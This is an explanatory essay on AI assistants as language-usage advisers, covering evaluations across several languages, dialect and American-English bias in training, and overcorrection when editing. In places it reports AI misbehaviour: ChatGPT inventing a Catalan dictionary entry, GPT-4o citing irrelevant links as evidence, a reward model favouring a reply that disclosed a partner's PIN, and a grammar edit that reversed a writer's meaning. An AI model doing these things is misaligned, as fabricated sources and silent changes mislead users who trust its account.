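The supporting material was much worse than the recommendations. One person asked whether *cerkev* ("church") could also refer to a mosque. GPT-4o pointed out that the dictionary defines the word broadly, as a building for religious rites, but that people use it almost exclusively for Christian buildings. It advised against using the word for a mosque and suggested several general terms, including *svetišče* ("sanctuary"), which the experts also recommended. It supported this advice with a quotation from an earlier answer by the advice service,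 but the link led to an unrelated topic. Most of the links in the experiment were similarly useless. In another reply, the model said that Slovenian has no adjective from *droži* ("dough starter"), although the portal it was supposed to consult lists one. It also misstated a codified rule by claiming that the names of prizes take a capital letter.

Thirty questions is a small sample, and "partly or fully" could include many answers that agreed only partly. The experts' answers weren't independent either, since Vranjek Ošlak works at the institute and co-wrote the one about *cerkev*. Even so, the gap between advice and evidence matters for contested usage. A correct answer about a settled spelling is useful without an explanation, but a user choosing between two accepted forms needs the evidence to decide.

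GPT-4o was also sometimes stricter than the experts and sometimes more permissive. Vranjek Ošlak connects this to a division among Slovenian linguists, some of whom keep close to the official rulebook of 2001 while others prefer to describe usage. A model that has learned from both may give one user a firm ruling and another a noncommittal answer. Asking it to name the authority behind each recommendation would at least make the difference visible, provided the authorities it named were real.

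An AI assistant can misreport what an official dictionary says. The Institute of Catalan Studies, the academy that sets the norm for Catalan, publishes its dictionary online and updates it twice a year. Ara's *Do you have questions about standard Catalan?* (2025) describes how the newspaper and Nicolau Dols, who heads the academy's language section, asked ChatGPT for the official names of everyday things. When Dols asked about the cardboard mount around a framed picture, ChatGPT answered *passepartout* and gave a definition that it attributed to the academy's dictionary, which has no such entry. The same thing happened with the words for a ship's cabin and an operating theatre.

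Ara doesn't give the version of ChatGPT or the total number of questions, so we can't derive an error rate from this. But an invented dictionary entry is a worse mistake than a wrong word. Someone who asks for the official term may be about to print it on a sign, and would normally rely on the citation to judge whether that is safe. An assistant with web access can avoid the problem by opening the entry before it cites the dictionary. An assistant without access can say that it is recalling the norm from memory and that the user should check.

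Norway's language council tested a different skill, whether chatbots can follow a codified norm in their own writing. For Språkrådet's *Språket i KI-genererte tekster* (2025), staff asked four of them for articles and short stories in "correct" Bokmål and "correct" Nynorsk, the country's two official written forms of Norwegian. Nynorsk is the less widely used. Experienced proofreaders then counted the mistakes per 100 words:

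| Chatbot | Bokmål | Nynorsk |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Le Chat (Mistral) | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| NorMistral | 1.3 | 2.3 |

A good part of the difference comes from grammar and word forms. Copilot made 0.08 grammatical errors per 100 words in Bokmål and 1.21 in Nynorsk. Some of the Nynorsk errors would have been harmless on their own, because Nynorsk often permits two forms and the proofreaders marked a text down for switching between them. A chatbot might also correctly state a rule that it breaks in its own prose. But a user who asks for correct Nynorsk and gets Nynorsk with Bokmål words mixed in has, in effect, received bad advice.

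### What models know about less documented languages

The less a language appears online, the less a model can rely on memory. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) measured this with the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database in which linguists have recorded up to 192 features for each of 2,660 languages. The study turned each feature into a multiple-choice question, such as whether a language has a single word for "hand" and "arm" or two separate words, or how large its set of consonants is.

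| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the commonest answer worldwide | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 24.6% |
| Guessing at random | 23.4% |

All three models did worse than a method that uses no information about the language in question and assumes it is like most others. Gemma barely beat random guessing.

The averages hide large differences between languages. On a sample of 100 well-documented languages, GPT-4o got about 70% right for English, Russian and modern Hebrew, but 25% for Maricopa, a language of Arizona. Its accuracy tended to be higher for languages with more digital text and tools (a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). The size of a language's Wikipedia predicted accuracy better than the language's family or region did.

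Linguists ask questions like these, but few users will ask how many consonants Maricopa has. The models also had to pick an option without explaining or looking anything up, which isn't how people normally use an assistant. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often a Slovenian or a Dane will get bad advice. But they are a reason to distrust an assistant's confident statements from memory about the grammar of a small language. Small languages also have the fewest dictionaries and corpora to check against, so for many of them an honest assistant would say that a fluent speaker would know better.

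### Giving a model vetted answers

A natural remedy is to supply the model with reliable sources, as the Dutch association Onze Taal ("Our Language") has tried. Its advice service answered 7,918 questions in 2025. The association's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*, describes a new kind of caller, who has an answer from ChatGPT and wants to know whether it is right. The staff find that these callers usually have good reason to doubt it.

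The association owns an archive of 60,000 questions answered by its own advisers. With the Dutch Language Institute, it used this archive to build a prototype assistant based on retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches the archive for the items most relevant to a user's question and passes them to a general language model, which composes a reply from them. "We thought, we've got an amazing database. How hard can it be?" the association's director, Vibeke Roeper, recalls in *A Dutch language assistant you can trust*, an account of the pilot by SIDN, the Dutch internet registry, whose fund helped pay for it.

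The prototype gave better answers than ChatGPT or Google's AI, but they were not reliable. Some began with material the advisers recognised from their own archive, but then became strange. Others added true but irrelevant information.

In one example, a user asked where the Dutch expression *ik ken je van haver tot gort* comes from. It means "I know you inside out" (literally "I know you from oats to pearl barley"). The prototype explained that oats and barley were once common foods, so naming both suggested a full range, like "from A to Z". This explanation is persuasive but untrue. The phrase was originally *van avere tot avere*, "from forefather to forefather". After the old word for a kinsman died out, people replaced it with a familiar word for oats. The correct account is freely available online.

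The team also had trouble deciding what the prototype should do when the archive held no direct answer. A system that always replies will sometimes be wrong, but users will often be disappointed if it replies only when it is sure. When the team trained the model to include a warning if the sources didn't cover a question, nearly every reply began with one, which users don't want either. An assistant could attach the warning only to the part of the answer that the sources don't support, although the pilot didn't show that a model can identify that part.

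Fieneke Jochemsen, who coordinates the advice service, says that people sometimes disregard a formal rule, so an adviser has to compare sources and think about the context. Retrieval helps most when somebody has already answered the same question. For a contested form in a new setting, the archive may contain the rule in one answer and the exception in another, and the model has to combine them. Old answers can also be out of date, so the system needs the date of each one, just as it would for a dictionary.

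The team asked professional language advisers to rate the answers, along with outside assessors who knew a lot about language but hadn't worked as advisers for the association. The most worrying result is that the outsiders often preferred the generic model's answers to the prototype's, even where the generic answers were less correct. Jochemsen puts this down to how clearly and confidently a general chatbot expresses itself.

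SIDN gives no scores and doesn't name the underlying model, so we can't tell how much better the prototype was or how often the assessors chose wrongly. But if people with language expertise often pick the less accurate answer, ordinary users are unlikely to do better, and a developer who improves an assistant by asking people which of two answers they prefer could make its advice worse.

### Frequency and readers' reactions

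The corpus linguist Mark Davies advises against relying on a model to report frequencies from memory, even though it has read far more than any corpus contains. Davies (2026), in *Why not just use AI instead of corpora?*, finds that models do poorly at producing corpus data themselves, such as a list of the nouns that most often follow *dark*. They do better when given the list and asked to rank it, or to say which words belong to fiction and which to academic writing. They are also fairly good at judging whether a construction is becoming more or less common, and good at explaining figures from a real corpus. The comparisons behind this advice date from 2025 and used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Davies has a business interest in the advice, because Davies runs a website that offers corpora with AI analysis built in, but it also fits what the Slovenian and Catalan tests found about invented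 support.

For *data is*, a model without a corpus can reasonably say that scientific writers prefer the plural, but it shouldn't give a percentage.

Models might also stand in for readers, which would be useful because surveys of readers are rare. Nguyen and Rosseel (2025), in *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, tested how well models do this. They wrote 70 pairs of short tweets that differed in the spelling of one word, such as *See you tomorrow* and *See you 2morrow*. 217 people from the UK rated how formal each tweet was and how careful its writer seemed, on scales from 0 to 100, and guessed the writer's age. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the same task with almost the same instructions.

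When the models saw both versions of a tweet together, their average ratings correlated strongly with people's, at 0.85 for GPT-5. But a high score on this measure takes little skill. Nguyen and Rosseel point out that a program that gave every standard spelling 99 or 100 and every unusual one 0 or 1 would reach about 0.72. A better test is whether a model can predict how much a particular spelling changes people's impression. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 0.58 on this test, GPT-5 scored 0.52 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.41. GPT-5's score fell to 0.17 when it saw only one version of a tweet at a time. An assistant estimating readers' reactions should therefore compare the two forms side by side.

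GPT-5 also made too much of carelessness. The table gives the average number of points that a writer lost for carefulness by using each kind of spelling:

| Spelling | Human raters | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| A number for letters (*l8* for *late*) | 34 | 62 |
| A dropped *g* (*workin*) | 41 | 53 |
| Swapped letters (*certianly*) | 50 | 72 |
| A slip to a nearby key (*shpuld*) | 57 | 73 |

The model, like people, rated typing errors as more careless than deliberate spellings, but it rated all seven kinds of spelling in the study more harshly than people did. If models judge contested usage in the same way, they will overstate the risk of writing *10 items or less* and steer users towards the safest form more often than real readers require. This is a guess, because spellings like *2morrow* are very different from usages like *data is*, and the raters knew that the study was about spelling.

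Ratings also varied far more between people than between repeated answers from the same model. Human ratings of a single tweet's formality had an average standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 17.4 points. When Nguyen and Rosseel put the same tweet to GPT-5 about twenty times, the average standard deviation was 6.7. Asking one model twenty times is more like asking one person twenty times than like asking twenty people. Users asking about contested usage also need to know that people disagree, so an assistant that predicts how readers will take *the data are* should mention that some expect it and others find it fussy.

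## Why models favour standard and American English

A British user might ask an assistant whether *they suggested he should apply* is correct. It's ordinary British English, but Americans more often write *they suggested he apply*, so an assistant that applies American norms without saying so may tell the user to drop *should*. That advice would be reasonable only if the user were writing for American readers.

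Language models favour standard varieties over others, and American English over British. Much of this bias comes from the text they are first trained on, but later training changes it too, and researchers have recently traced it from one stage of training to the next.

### What researchers found in 2024

Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, sent GPT-3.5 Turbo about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English. For each variety they picked ten distinctive features, such as the missing article in Kenyan English *all I wish you is happy stay*. They then compared how many of these features appeared in the messages and in the replies:

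| Variety of the messages | Features in replies, as a share of features in messages |
|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% |
| Standard British | 72% |
| Indian | 16% |
| Nigerian | 13% |
| Kenyan | 10% |
| Irish | 4% |
| African American, Scottish, Singaporean | 3% each |
| Jamaican | 2% |

The British figure overstates how well the replies preserved British English, because the eight British grammatical features they kept are all grammatical in American English too. Spelling is a clearer test because the two varieties differ there. About 45% of the British messages had distinctively British spelling, but only about 5% of the replies did.

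Native speakers of each variety also rated the replies. Compared with replies to American and British messages, they found replies to the other eight varieties 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping and 15% more condescending on average, though also about 10% more respectful.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, found that models were more likely to suggest that speakers of African American English should have less prestigious jobs, be convicted of crimes and be sentenced to death. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) showed that the problem persists and isn't confined to American models. It tested ten models, including some from East Asia and the Middle East. Nine linked African American English with negative traits when the speaker was a prospective neighbour, and all ten did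 so when the speaker was a prospective roommate. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found similar prejudice against speakers of dialects such as Bavarian.

None of these studies asked a model which form of a sentence is correct. A model that associates a dialect with bad character may well be quicker to call the dialect's grammar wrong, but that is an inference. It is also an inference that a model giving advice applies the norms of the English it writes.

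### Mostly American text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) measures how American that text is by comparing the frequencies of 1,813 pairs of American and British forms in six pretraining collections. Some pairs differ in spelling (*color* and *colour*) and others in vocabulary (*apartment* and *flat*). The American share ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in a collection of books for spelling, and from 61% to 75% for vocabulary.

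Word pairs miss differences in grammar and phrasing, such as whether *should* follows *suggested he*. Nayeem and Rafiei therefore built a score called DiAlign, which works as follows:

1. It splits a text into overlapping runs of two to five words and looks up how often each run occurs in American and in British books.
2. It takes the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. A phrase four times as common in American books gets 2 points for American English.
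3. It multiplies the points by a weight that is close to 0 for phrases about equally common on both sides and close to 1 for phrases found almost entirely on one side. In this example the weight is 0.6, so the phrase contributes 1.2 points. Phrases that contain a word from the list of pairs count extra.
4. It divides the American points by all the points, and classes the text as American if the result is over half.

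DiAlign identified the right country for 93% of 1,500 news passages from HuffPost and the BBC. This broader measure also shows all six collections leaning American, by between 72% and 80%.

The imbalance extends to the tokeniser, the program that splits text into the tokens a model reads and writes. GPT-4o's tokeniser needs 4.5% more tokens for the British spellings than for the American ones, and 16% more for the British vocabulary. Some of the spelling gap may be due to length, since British spellings like *colour* and *travelling* often have an extra letter. Developers also reuse each other's tokenisers. StableLM-2 comes from a British company, but its tokeniser splits every word on both lists exactly as GPT-4's does.

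Nayeem and Rafiei then tested whether models rate British forms as less likely in context. They used pairs of sentences that differed only in the regional form and had the same number of tokens, so tokenisation couldn't explain the result. All ten models gave the British sentence a lower probability.

Models also tend to favour standard English over dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models the line "But I ain't doing no dishes". For five, "I'm going to stay in my room" was a more likely continuation than "Imma stay in my room", even though the speaker had just used African American English. Over the whole test, all six tended to favour the standard continuation, and grammatical features triggered this preference most strongly.

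Dutch has a similar imbalance. According to The Low Countries' *It's all Double Dutch to ChatGPT* (2026), 18 of the 20 largest websites used to train Dutch chatbots have addresses in the Netherlands, two are Belgian and none is from Suriname, where Dutch is also an official language. A Belgian who asks what is correct in Dutch therefore risks being given the usage of the Netherlands, just as a Briton who asks about English risks being given American usage.

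When the ten models in Nayeem and Rafiei's last experiment answered questions in about 50 words, most of their answers came out American. Asking for British English helped, but not reliably. These are the shares of answers to formal, encyclopedic questions that DiAlign classed as American:

| Model | Asked for English | Asked for British English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 42% |
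| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 42% |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 74% | 70% |

DiAlign's overall results on the news passages imply that it misclassified at most about one British passage in ten, so its errors alone are unlikely to explain the 40% or more in the last column. But short answers may be harder to classify than news, and newer models may follow the instruction better.

### Learning from better and worse replies

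After pretraining, developers train a model to behave as an assistant. This post-training usually starts with fine-tuning on example questions and answers. In the preference stage that follows, the model learns from pairs of replies to the same request, one marked as better. The people or programs that write the examples and choose between the replies mostly work with standard American text. Nayeem and Rafiei searched 21 public post-training datasets for the words on their list and found that 76% of the matches were American forms, rising to 81% in the preference and safety data. In all five model families where they could compare versions, British forms were at a greater disadvantage after post-training than before.

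Some developers use a reward model in the preference stage. This is a separate model trained to predict which reply people would choose. The assistant then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly, so any bias in the scores can pass to the assistant. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse reply. They also translated this material into African American English, using software whose rules had been checked by speakers of the variety.

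All 17 reward models picked the better reply less often in the version translated into African American English. The average drop was 4 percentage points, and it was statistically significant for 12 of the models. In one case, where the user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, a reward model scored a refusal higher when the question was in standard English, but scored a reply that gave out a number higher when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" All 17 also scored standard English replies above African American English ones, even when the request was in African American English.

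The translations are a weak point because some may have sounded awkward, which a reward model might reasonably mark down. Speakers rated the output of the software that respelled words to reflect pronunciation only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. When Mire and colleagues used pairs of texts written by people, the results were mixed, and slightly more of the models favoured African American English than standard English. But these texts were mostly social media posts with no request attached, which is not what reward models normally score. So the evidence that reward models steer replies towards the standard is quite good for machine-translated text but unclear for text written by people.

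### Following ten families of models through training

Tests of finished models can't show which stage of training produced the default. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore used ten families of open models whose developers had released a version after each stage of post-training. They prepared 287 requests for things like advice and explanations, each in Standard American English and six other varieties. In one request, a speaker of African American English buys theatre tickets for "my sister, who keep dragging me to the movies", where the Standard American English version has *keeps*.

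Their main measure, the convergence ratio, shows how far a model's replies move towards the user's variety:

> convergence ratio = (variety features in replies to the variety request − variety features in replies to its standard twin) ÷ (variety features in the variety request − variety features in its standard twin)

For example, if the British version of a request has five more British spellings per 100 words than the American version, and the reply to the British version has one more than the reply to the American version, the ratio is 0.2. A ratio of 1 means that the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means that the model writes the same way to both users. For most grammatical features, the researchers measured how often the feature occurred in the places where it could have. They ignored any run of four words that the reply shared with the request, so repeating a phrase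 such as *keep dragging me to* did not count.

After pretraining, OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, carried over about a sixth of a user's British spelling (a ratio of 0.171). The ratio fell to 0.120 after fine-tuning and 0.058 after the preference stage, then stayed at 0.060 after a last round of reinforcement learning. The preference stage made nine of the ten families match British spelling less, and all ten match informal style less. Formal style was the exception, since OLMo-2-7B still answered formal requests more formally than others.

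The pattern was different for African American English, which the model rarely used even before fine-tuning. When the pretrained OLMo-2-7B continued a user's text, the ratio was 0.022, and it dropped to nearly zero after fine-tuning. The model could still produce the variety, though. When Kou and colleagues asked for a reply in African American English, it used the variety's features at 57% of the rate in authentic text, compared with about 1% without that request.

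Five commercial chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude from 2026, matched African American English just as rarely. But they kept some British spelling (0.089 to 0.207) and answered Nigerian Pidgin partly in Pidgin (ratios from 0.116 to 0.502). So an assistant can be trained to follow a user's variety, at least when the variety is as distinct as Pidgin.

### A preference that the replies don't show

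Two models that answer everyone in standard English may still have learned different things, so Kou and colleagues also measured what the preference stage pushed each model towards. They took two replies with the same content, one in standard English and one with the user's own features, and checked how much this stage had raised or lowered the probability of each. They then compared the shift for a user who wrote in the variety with the shift for a user who wrote in standard English. A positive difference means that the training favoured matching users who write in the variety.

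In all ten model families, the preference stage favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, even after adjustment for the length of the replies and how likely each had been beforehand. The average gap was 0.020 nats per token, or about 2% in relative probability for each token, which adds up over a long reply. For African American English alone, the training worked against matching in nine of the ten families.

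This could have happened without anyone intending it. Under 1% of the requests in the two preference datasets the team checked contained recognisable dialect, so annotators had very few chances to mark it down. The team also found that pretrained models already followed British spelling more than stigmatised dialects. Preference training reduced how much models followed all of these varieties, but it did not create that ranking.

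The evidence for the hidden preference is tentative for several reasons. The team chose this test after registering its plans. The test it had registered gave results in the same direction in nine families, but they were clearly above zero in only two. Without the adjustment, one of the largest models showed the opposite pattern. The comparison also sets spelling against grammar and vocabulary, and spelling might be easier for a model to match for reasons unrelated to prestige. However, ease may not fully explain the result, because Singlish particles such as *lah* are also single words that a model can add without changing the grammar, yet in seven of the ten families training pushed them and British spelling in opposite directions.

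### Training a model to match its user

Kou and colleagues tried to remedy this by adding preference pairs in which the better reply matches the user's dialect. They tested African American English and Singlish on OLMo-2-1B, an even smaller model. Adding up to 20,000 pairs (14% of the preference data) made no difference. At 60,000 pairs, a third of the data, the model began to match its users' dialects, but it also inserted dialect into replies to people who had written standard English.

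They then designed what they call calibrated accommodation pairs, which teach the model when to stop as well as when to start:

- For a user who writes in dialect, a reply with about as many dialect features as the user's own message beats a standard reply.
- For the same user, that reply also beats one with dialect features in every sentence.
- For a user who writes standard English, a standard reply beats one full of dialect.

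The table compares the results with those of the simpler pairs, which only reward dialect. The convergence ratio here covers features that the model hadn't seen in the added pairs:

| Measure | No dialect pairs | Simple pairs | Calibrated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence ratio | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.176 |
| Singlish features, relative to the user's rate | 0 | 2.59 | 0.79 |
| African American English features, relative to the user's rate | 0 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
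| Dialect features per 100 words for standard English users | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Dialect features per 100 words after a request for standard English | 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

Trained on calibrated pairs, the model matched its users more closely and stopped inserting dialect where nobody had used it. The contrast between better and worse replies seems to matter, because fine-tuning on the matching replies alone had no effect. But the method met only two of its five preset targets. Replies to speakers of African American English still used far fewer of the dialect's features than the users' own messages. The failure in the last row is the most serious for a usage assistant, since a user who asks for standard English should get it. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the gain was only 0.017, just short of the preset minimum of 0.02.

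Software generated all the dialect requests by rule, and nobody checked whether they sounded natural, so the method may work differently with real users. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) also found that every stage of building a model adds to the disadvantage of dialect speakers, and that individual remedies reduce the gap they target without closing the underlying one.

### Is the default an ideology?

In *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2026) argue that this is more than a technical shortcoming because assistants can strengthen standard language ideology, the belief in one correct variety. Users tend to trust automated answers, so if every answer is in standard American English, and people get better service when they write it, they may conclude that it's the proper way to write. Speakers of other varieties then have a reason to switch before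 they ask their question.

Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, looks at the people who build and train the models. Developers choose the training text and tell annotators to reward correctness and consistency, which in practice favours standard English. Ugwuanyi cites interviews with annotators in countries such as India, Kenya and Nigeria, who felt that strict instructions based on Western norms kept their English out of the data. Public arguments about which words "sound like AI", such as *delve*, can also cast suspicion on their English.

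The measurements match the hierarchy that this account predicts, with British spelling above African American English, but they don't show that anyone's beliefs caused it. A system that learns to predict text will favour common forms over rare ones even if everyone involved thinks all varieties are equal, and the prestige order appears before annotators compare any replies. Smith and colleagues answer that scarcity is itself a product of the ideology, because institutions decided whose language to digitise and developers' filters for web text disproportionately remove non-standard English. That is plausible as history, but it makes the theory hard to test, since nearly any imbalance in the data would count in its favour.

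The remedy depends on the cause. More dialect text would solve the problem if rarity were the only cause, but Kou and colleagues' simple pairs show that extra data can make a model that didn't use a dialect start to exaggerate it. Developers could also rewrite the instructions to annotators, but the pretrained model would still favour standard and American English.

Ugwuanyi also sees possibilities in what the linguist Christian Mair calls the "standardisation paradox", in which AI makes English both more uniform and more varied. Models give most people the same standard English, but they were also trained on forum posts, video transcripts and the work of annotators around the world. OLMo-2-7B fits this description fairly well, since it almost never used African American English unprompted but could produce a good deal of it on request.

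### Three replies to the critique

Smith and colleagues acknowledge an older argument that a standard helps people understand each other and gives them access to education and public offices, but they reply that these benefits have never reached everyone equally. Still, many speakers of other varieties want an assistant to use the standard at least some of the time. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans how AI tools should write in seven situations. Participants tended to want mainstream American English in formal situations such as email and were more open to African American English in casual ones. Many wanted a way to switch between the two themselves.

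Imitating a user's dialect also carries risks. When Fleisig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to match the style of each message, native speakers found the replies more stereotyping and less responsive to what the message said. GPT-4's replies showed better comprehension but more stereotyping. One Singaporean called the "super exaggerated Singlish" in a reply "slightly cringeworthy". Ugwuanyi describes a trial in which ChatGPT, asked to write an academic abstract in Nigerian English, filled it with elements of Nigerian Pidgin, a different variety.

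Newer models also adapt poorly to how people of different social classes write. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5, by having them continue posts from online communities of richer and poorer people. The models adjusted their style only slightly, and they exaggerated some of the differences when the prompt named the writer's class.

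Sandoval and colleagues got a better result. Black American raters judged African American English from three models to be as authentic as transcripts of real speech, and neither mocking nor offensive. The prompts may explain the difference, since these models received several genuine examples, whereas GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received only the message and an instruction to match it. But even good imitation may be unwelcome. In *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026), linguists reviewed the recorded grammatical features of their own native varieties and said an AI model should avoid up to 90% of them in its replies, depending on the variety.

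Both Smith and colleagues and Kou and colleagues conclude that speakers should decide, but speakers disagree. Among those who rated ChatGPT's replies, a Nigerian was glad that it responded "like people like me", while a speaker of African American English was "somewhat disturbed" by the thought of chatbots reproducing that variety. Sandoval and colleagues' survey was small, and most respondents had been to college. It is better evidence for giving each user a choice than for any particular default for a whole community. Smith and colleagues would want more than a setting in a menu, because a few companies would still decide which choices to offer.

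An assistant can avoid much of this dilemma when answering questions about correctness, because it can write in one variety of English while applying the rules of another. It can explain in plain standard English that *he don't never come here no more* follows the grammar of the user's dialect. A Nigerian who asks about a Nigerian expression needs an accurate account of Nigerian usage, which the assistant can give without imitating how Nigerians speak.

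### Choosing whose rules apply

To decide which variety's rules to apply, an assistant can take the following steps and stop at the first one that gives an answer:

1. Follow an explicit request, such as "in British English" or "for *The Economist*".
2. If there isn't one, use the norms of the intended readers.
3. If the user hasn't said who the readers are, look for cues in the text.
4. If the cues don't settle it, state an assumption or ask.

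Suppose the user asks whether *they suggested he should apply* is correct in British English. The request settles the matter:

> Yes, that's normal British English. "They suggested he apply" is also correct and sounds a little more formal.

The assistant still has to check that its answer describes British usage, because models often drift back to American English after a request for British. Naming a variety can also increase prejudice. Bui and colleagues found that models showed more of it when the prompt stated that someone spoke a German dialect than when it only included a sample of the dialect. A user who writes "I speak Bavarian" should get an answer that follows Bavarian norms, with no change in tone.

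Now suppose the same British user is writing a reference for an American university. The readers' norms matter more here than the writer's:

> For American readers I'd write "They suggested he apply". Your version isn't a mistake, but Americans use "should" less often after "suggested".

The difference can affect meaning as well as style. Some British writers use *they suggested he applied* to mean that he should apply, but an American may think he had already applied. If a user explicitly asks to sound British to American readers, that request takes priority.

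Cues in the text are less reliable. A user who writes *organisation* and *colour* is probably not American, but could be British, Irish, Australian, Indian or Nigerian. Oh and colleagues gave 17 models constructed conversations in nine varieties of English and asked them to identify the variety. The best models were right only about 70% of the time, and none reached 40% for Canadian English. The models usually mistook Canadian and Philippine English for American, and Irish, Scottish and Indian English for British. An assistant should therefore use cues to choose between sets of rules, not to tell users where they come from. For example, the difference between British and Irish English may not matter when the question is about *suggested he should apply*.

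An accurate cue can also mislead. If someone asks in African American English about a sentence in a job application, their wording shows how they write to a chatbot, but it is weak evidence of how they want to write to an employer. The application is better evidence of that. The people Sandoval and colleagues surveyed mostly wanted mainstream English for email.

When the cues are weak, the assistant can name its assumption and add the other answer if it's short:

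> It's correct. I'm assuming British English because you wrote "organisation". If your readers are American, "they suggested he apply" is more usual.

This takes the user a few seconds to read, whereas asking first would make them send another message. Asking is worthwhile when the choice affects a lot of text and the user would have to undo a wrong choice later. If someone wants one rule for every *suggest*, *recommend* and *insist* in a 300-page manual, the assistant should first ask where the manual's readers live.

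## Correcting a user's text without being asked for a ruling

Many users never ask which form is correct. They paste in an email or an essay and ask the assistant to check it, and the assistant changes some of the words. These edits prescribe usage without stating a rule. A user who sees *outwith* changed to *outside* will reasonably conclude that *outwith* was worse, although the assistant never said so and gave no evidence. If the assistant had given a ruling, the user could have asked for its source, but a silent change gives them no claim to question and looks just like the correction of a real mistake.

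The main danger is overcorrection, which means changing an acceptable form as if it were an error. Because models are biased towards standard and American forms, their unnecessary changes will probably introduce those forms.

### Sorting the changes

Before changing anything, an assistant can decide what kind of change it would be:

| Kind of change | Test | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The original breaks every norm that the user could plausibly want to follow | Make the change and say what it was |
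| Acceptable variant | Some competent users or authorities accept the original, and others prefer something else | Leave it, but flag it if the intended readers may misunderstand it or object |
| Matter of style | The original is correct, and the change would only make it smoother, shorter or more formal | Leave it, or offer to do it separately |

The user's request can move a change from one row to another. *Colour* is an acceptable variant, but the assistant has to change it if the user asks for American spelling. If the user asks for a more polished text, the task includes changes of style.

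Sometimes the assistant can tell that something is wrong but not what the writer meant. A learner who writes *I live there for two years* may mean *I lived there* or *I've lived there*, and only the second implies that the writer still lives there. If the rest of the text doesn't make the meaning clear, the assistant should show both options.

Flagging a usage also suggests that it may be wrong, so the assistant should do so sparingly and give a reason based on the readers.

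### One paragraph, edited twice

Suppose the secretary of a sports club asks an assistant to check this notice to members:

> Sorry, the hall is shut this week while we wait for a new boiler. Members can still pick up there kit, but please ring first if you're coming outwith office hours. Hopefully we'll be open again on Monday.

*There* written for *their* is a mistake in every variety of English. *Outwith* is the normal Scottish word for "outside", even in formal writing, but many people elsewhere don't know it. *Hopefully* meaning "I hope" is disputed, and some readers still dislike it.

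A bad edit might be:

> We are sorry that the hall will be closed this week while we wait for a new boiler to be installed. Members may still collect their kit, but please call first if you plan to visit outside office hours. We hope to reopen on Monday.

The assistant's version is grammatical and corrects the error, but it also makes about ten other changes, so the secretary can't tell which one was necessary. The secretary may decide that *outwith* is a mistake, and members may wonder who wrote the notice.

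A good edit makes one change and explains it:

> I made one correction, "their kit" instead of "there kit":
>
> Sorry, the hall is shut this week while we wait for a new boiler. Members can still pick up their kit, but please ring first if you're coming outwith office hours. Hopefully we'll be open again on Monday.
>
> "Outwith" is standard in Scotland. If some of your members come from elsewhere, "outside" would be clearer.

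The assistant doesn't mention *hopefully*, because few people will mind it in a club notice. It might flag the word in a letter to a publisher with a strict house style. If the secretary had said that all the members live in Glasgow, the note about *outwith* would be unnecessary too.

### How much models change

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares editing by models with editing by people. It uses 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then revised after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts to three small models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku), with and without the expert's comments, and asked for five kinds of revision, including grammar only, "minimal" and general.

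The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models' "minimal" revisions contained 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns, which made the essays less personal.

These figures look damning, but the "minimal" instruction actually read "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". A model that rewrites an essay on request isn't overcorrecting. "Revise this essay for grammar" is a fairer test. The researchers measured how far each revision moved an essay on a map that places texts with similar meanings close together. Without the expert's comments, the average shifts were:

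| Model | Grammar only | "Minimal" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.05 | 0.24 |

A request for grammar alone therefore kept these models much closer to the original. On a second map, made with different software, edits that included the expert's comments shifted the text about three times as far as grammar edits did. The comments also dealt with claims and evidence, so they may have led the models to change the content.

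A grammar edit can reverse a writer's meaning. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, and Claude's grammar edit changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". A user who only skimmed the result for commas could easily miss the change.

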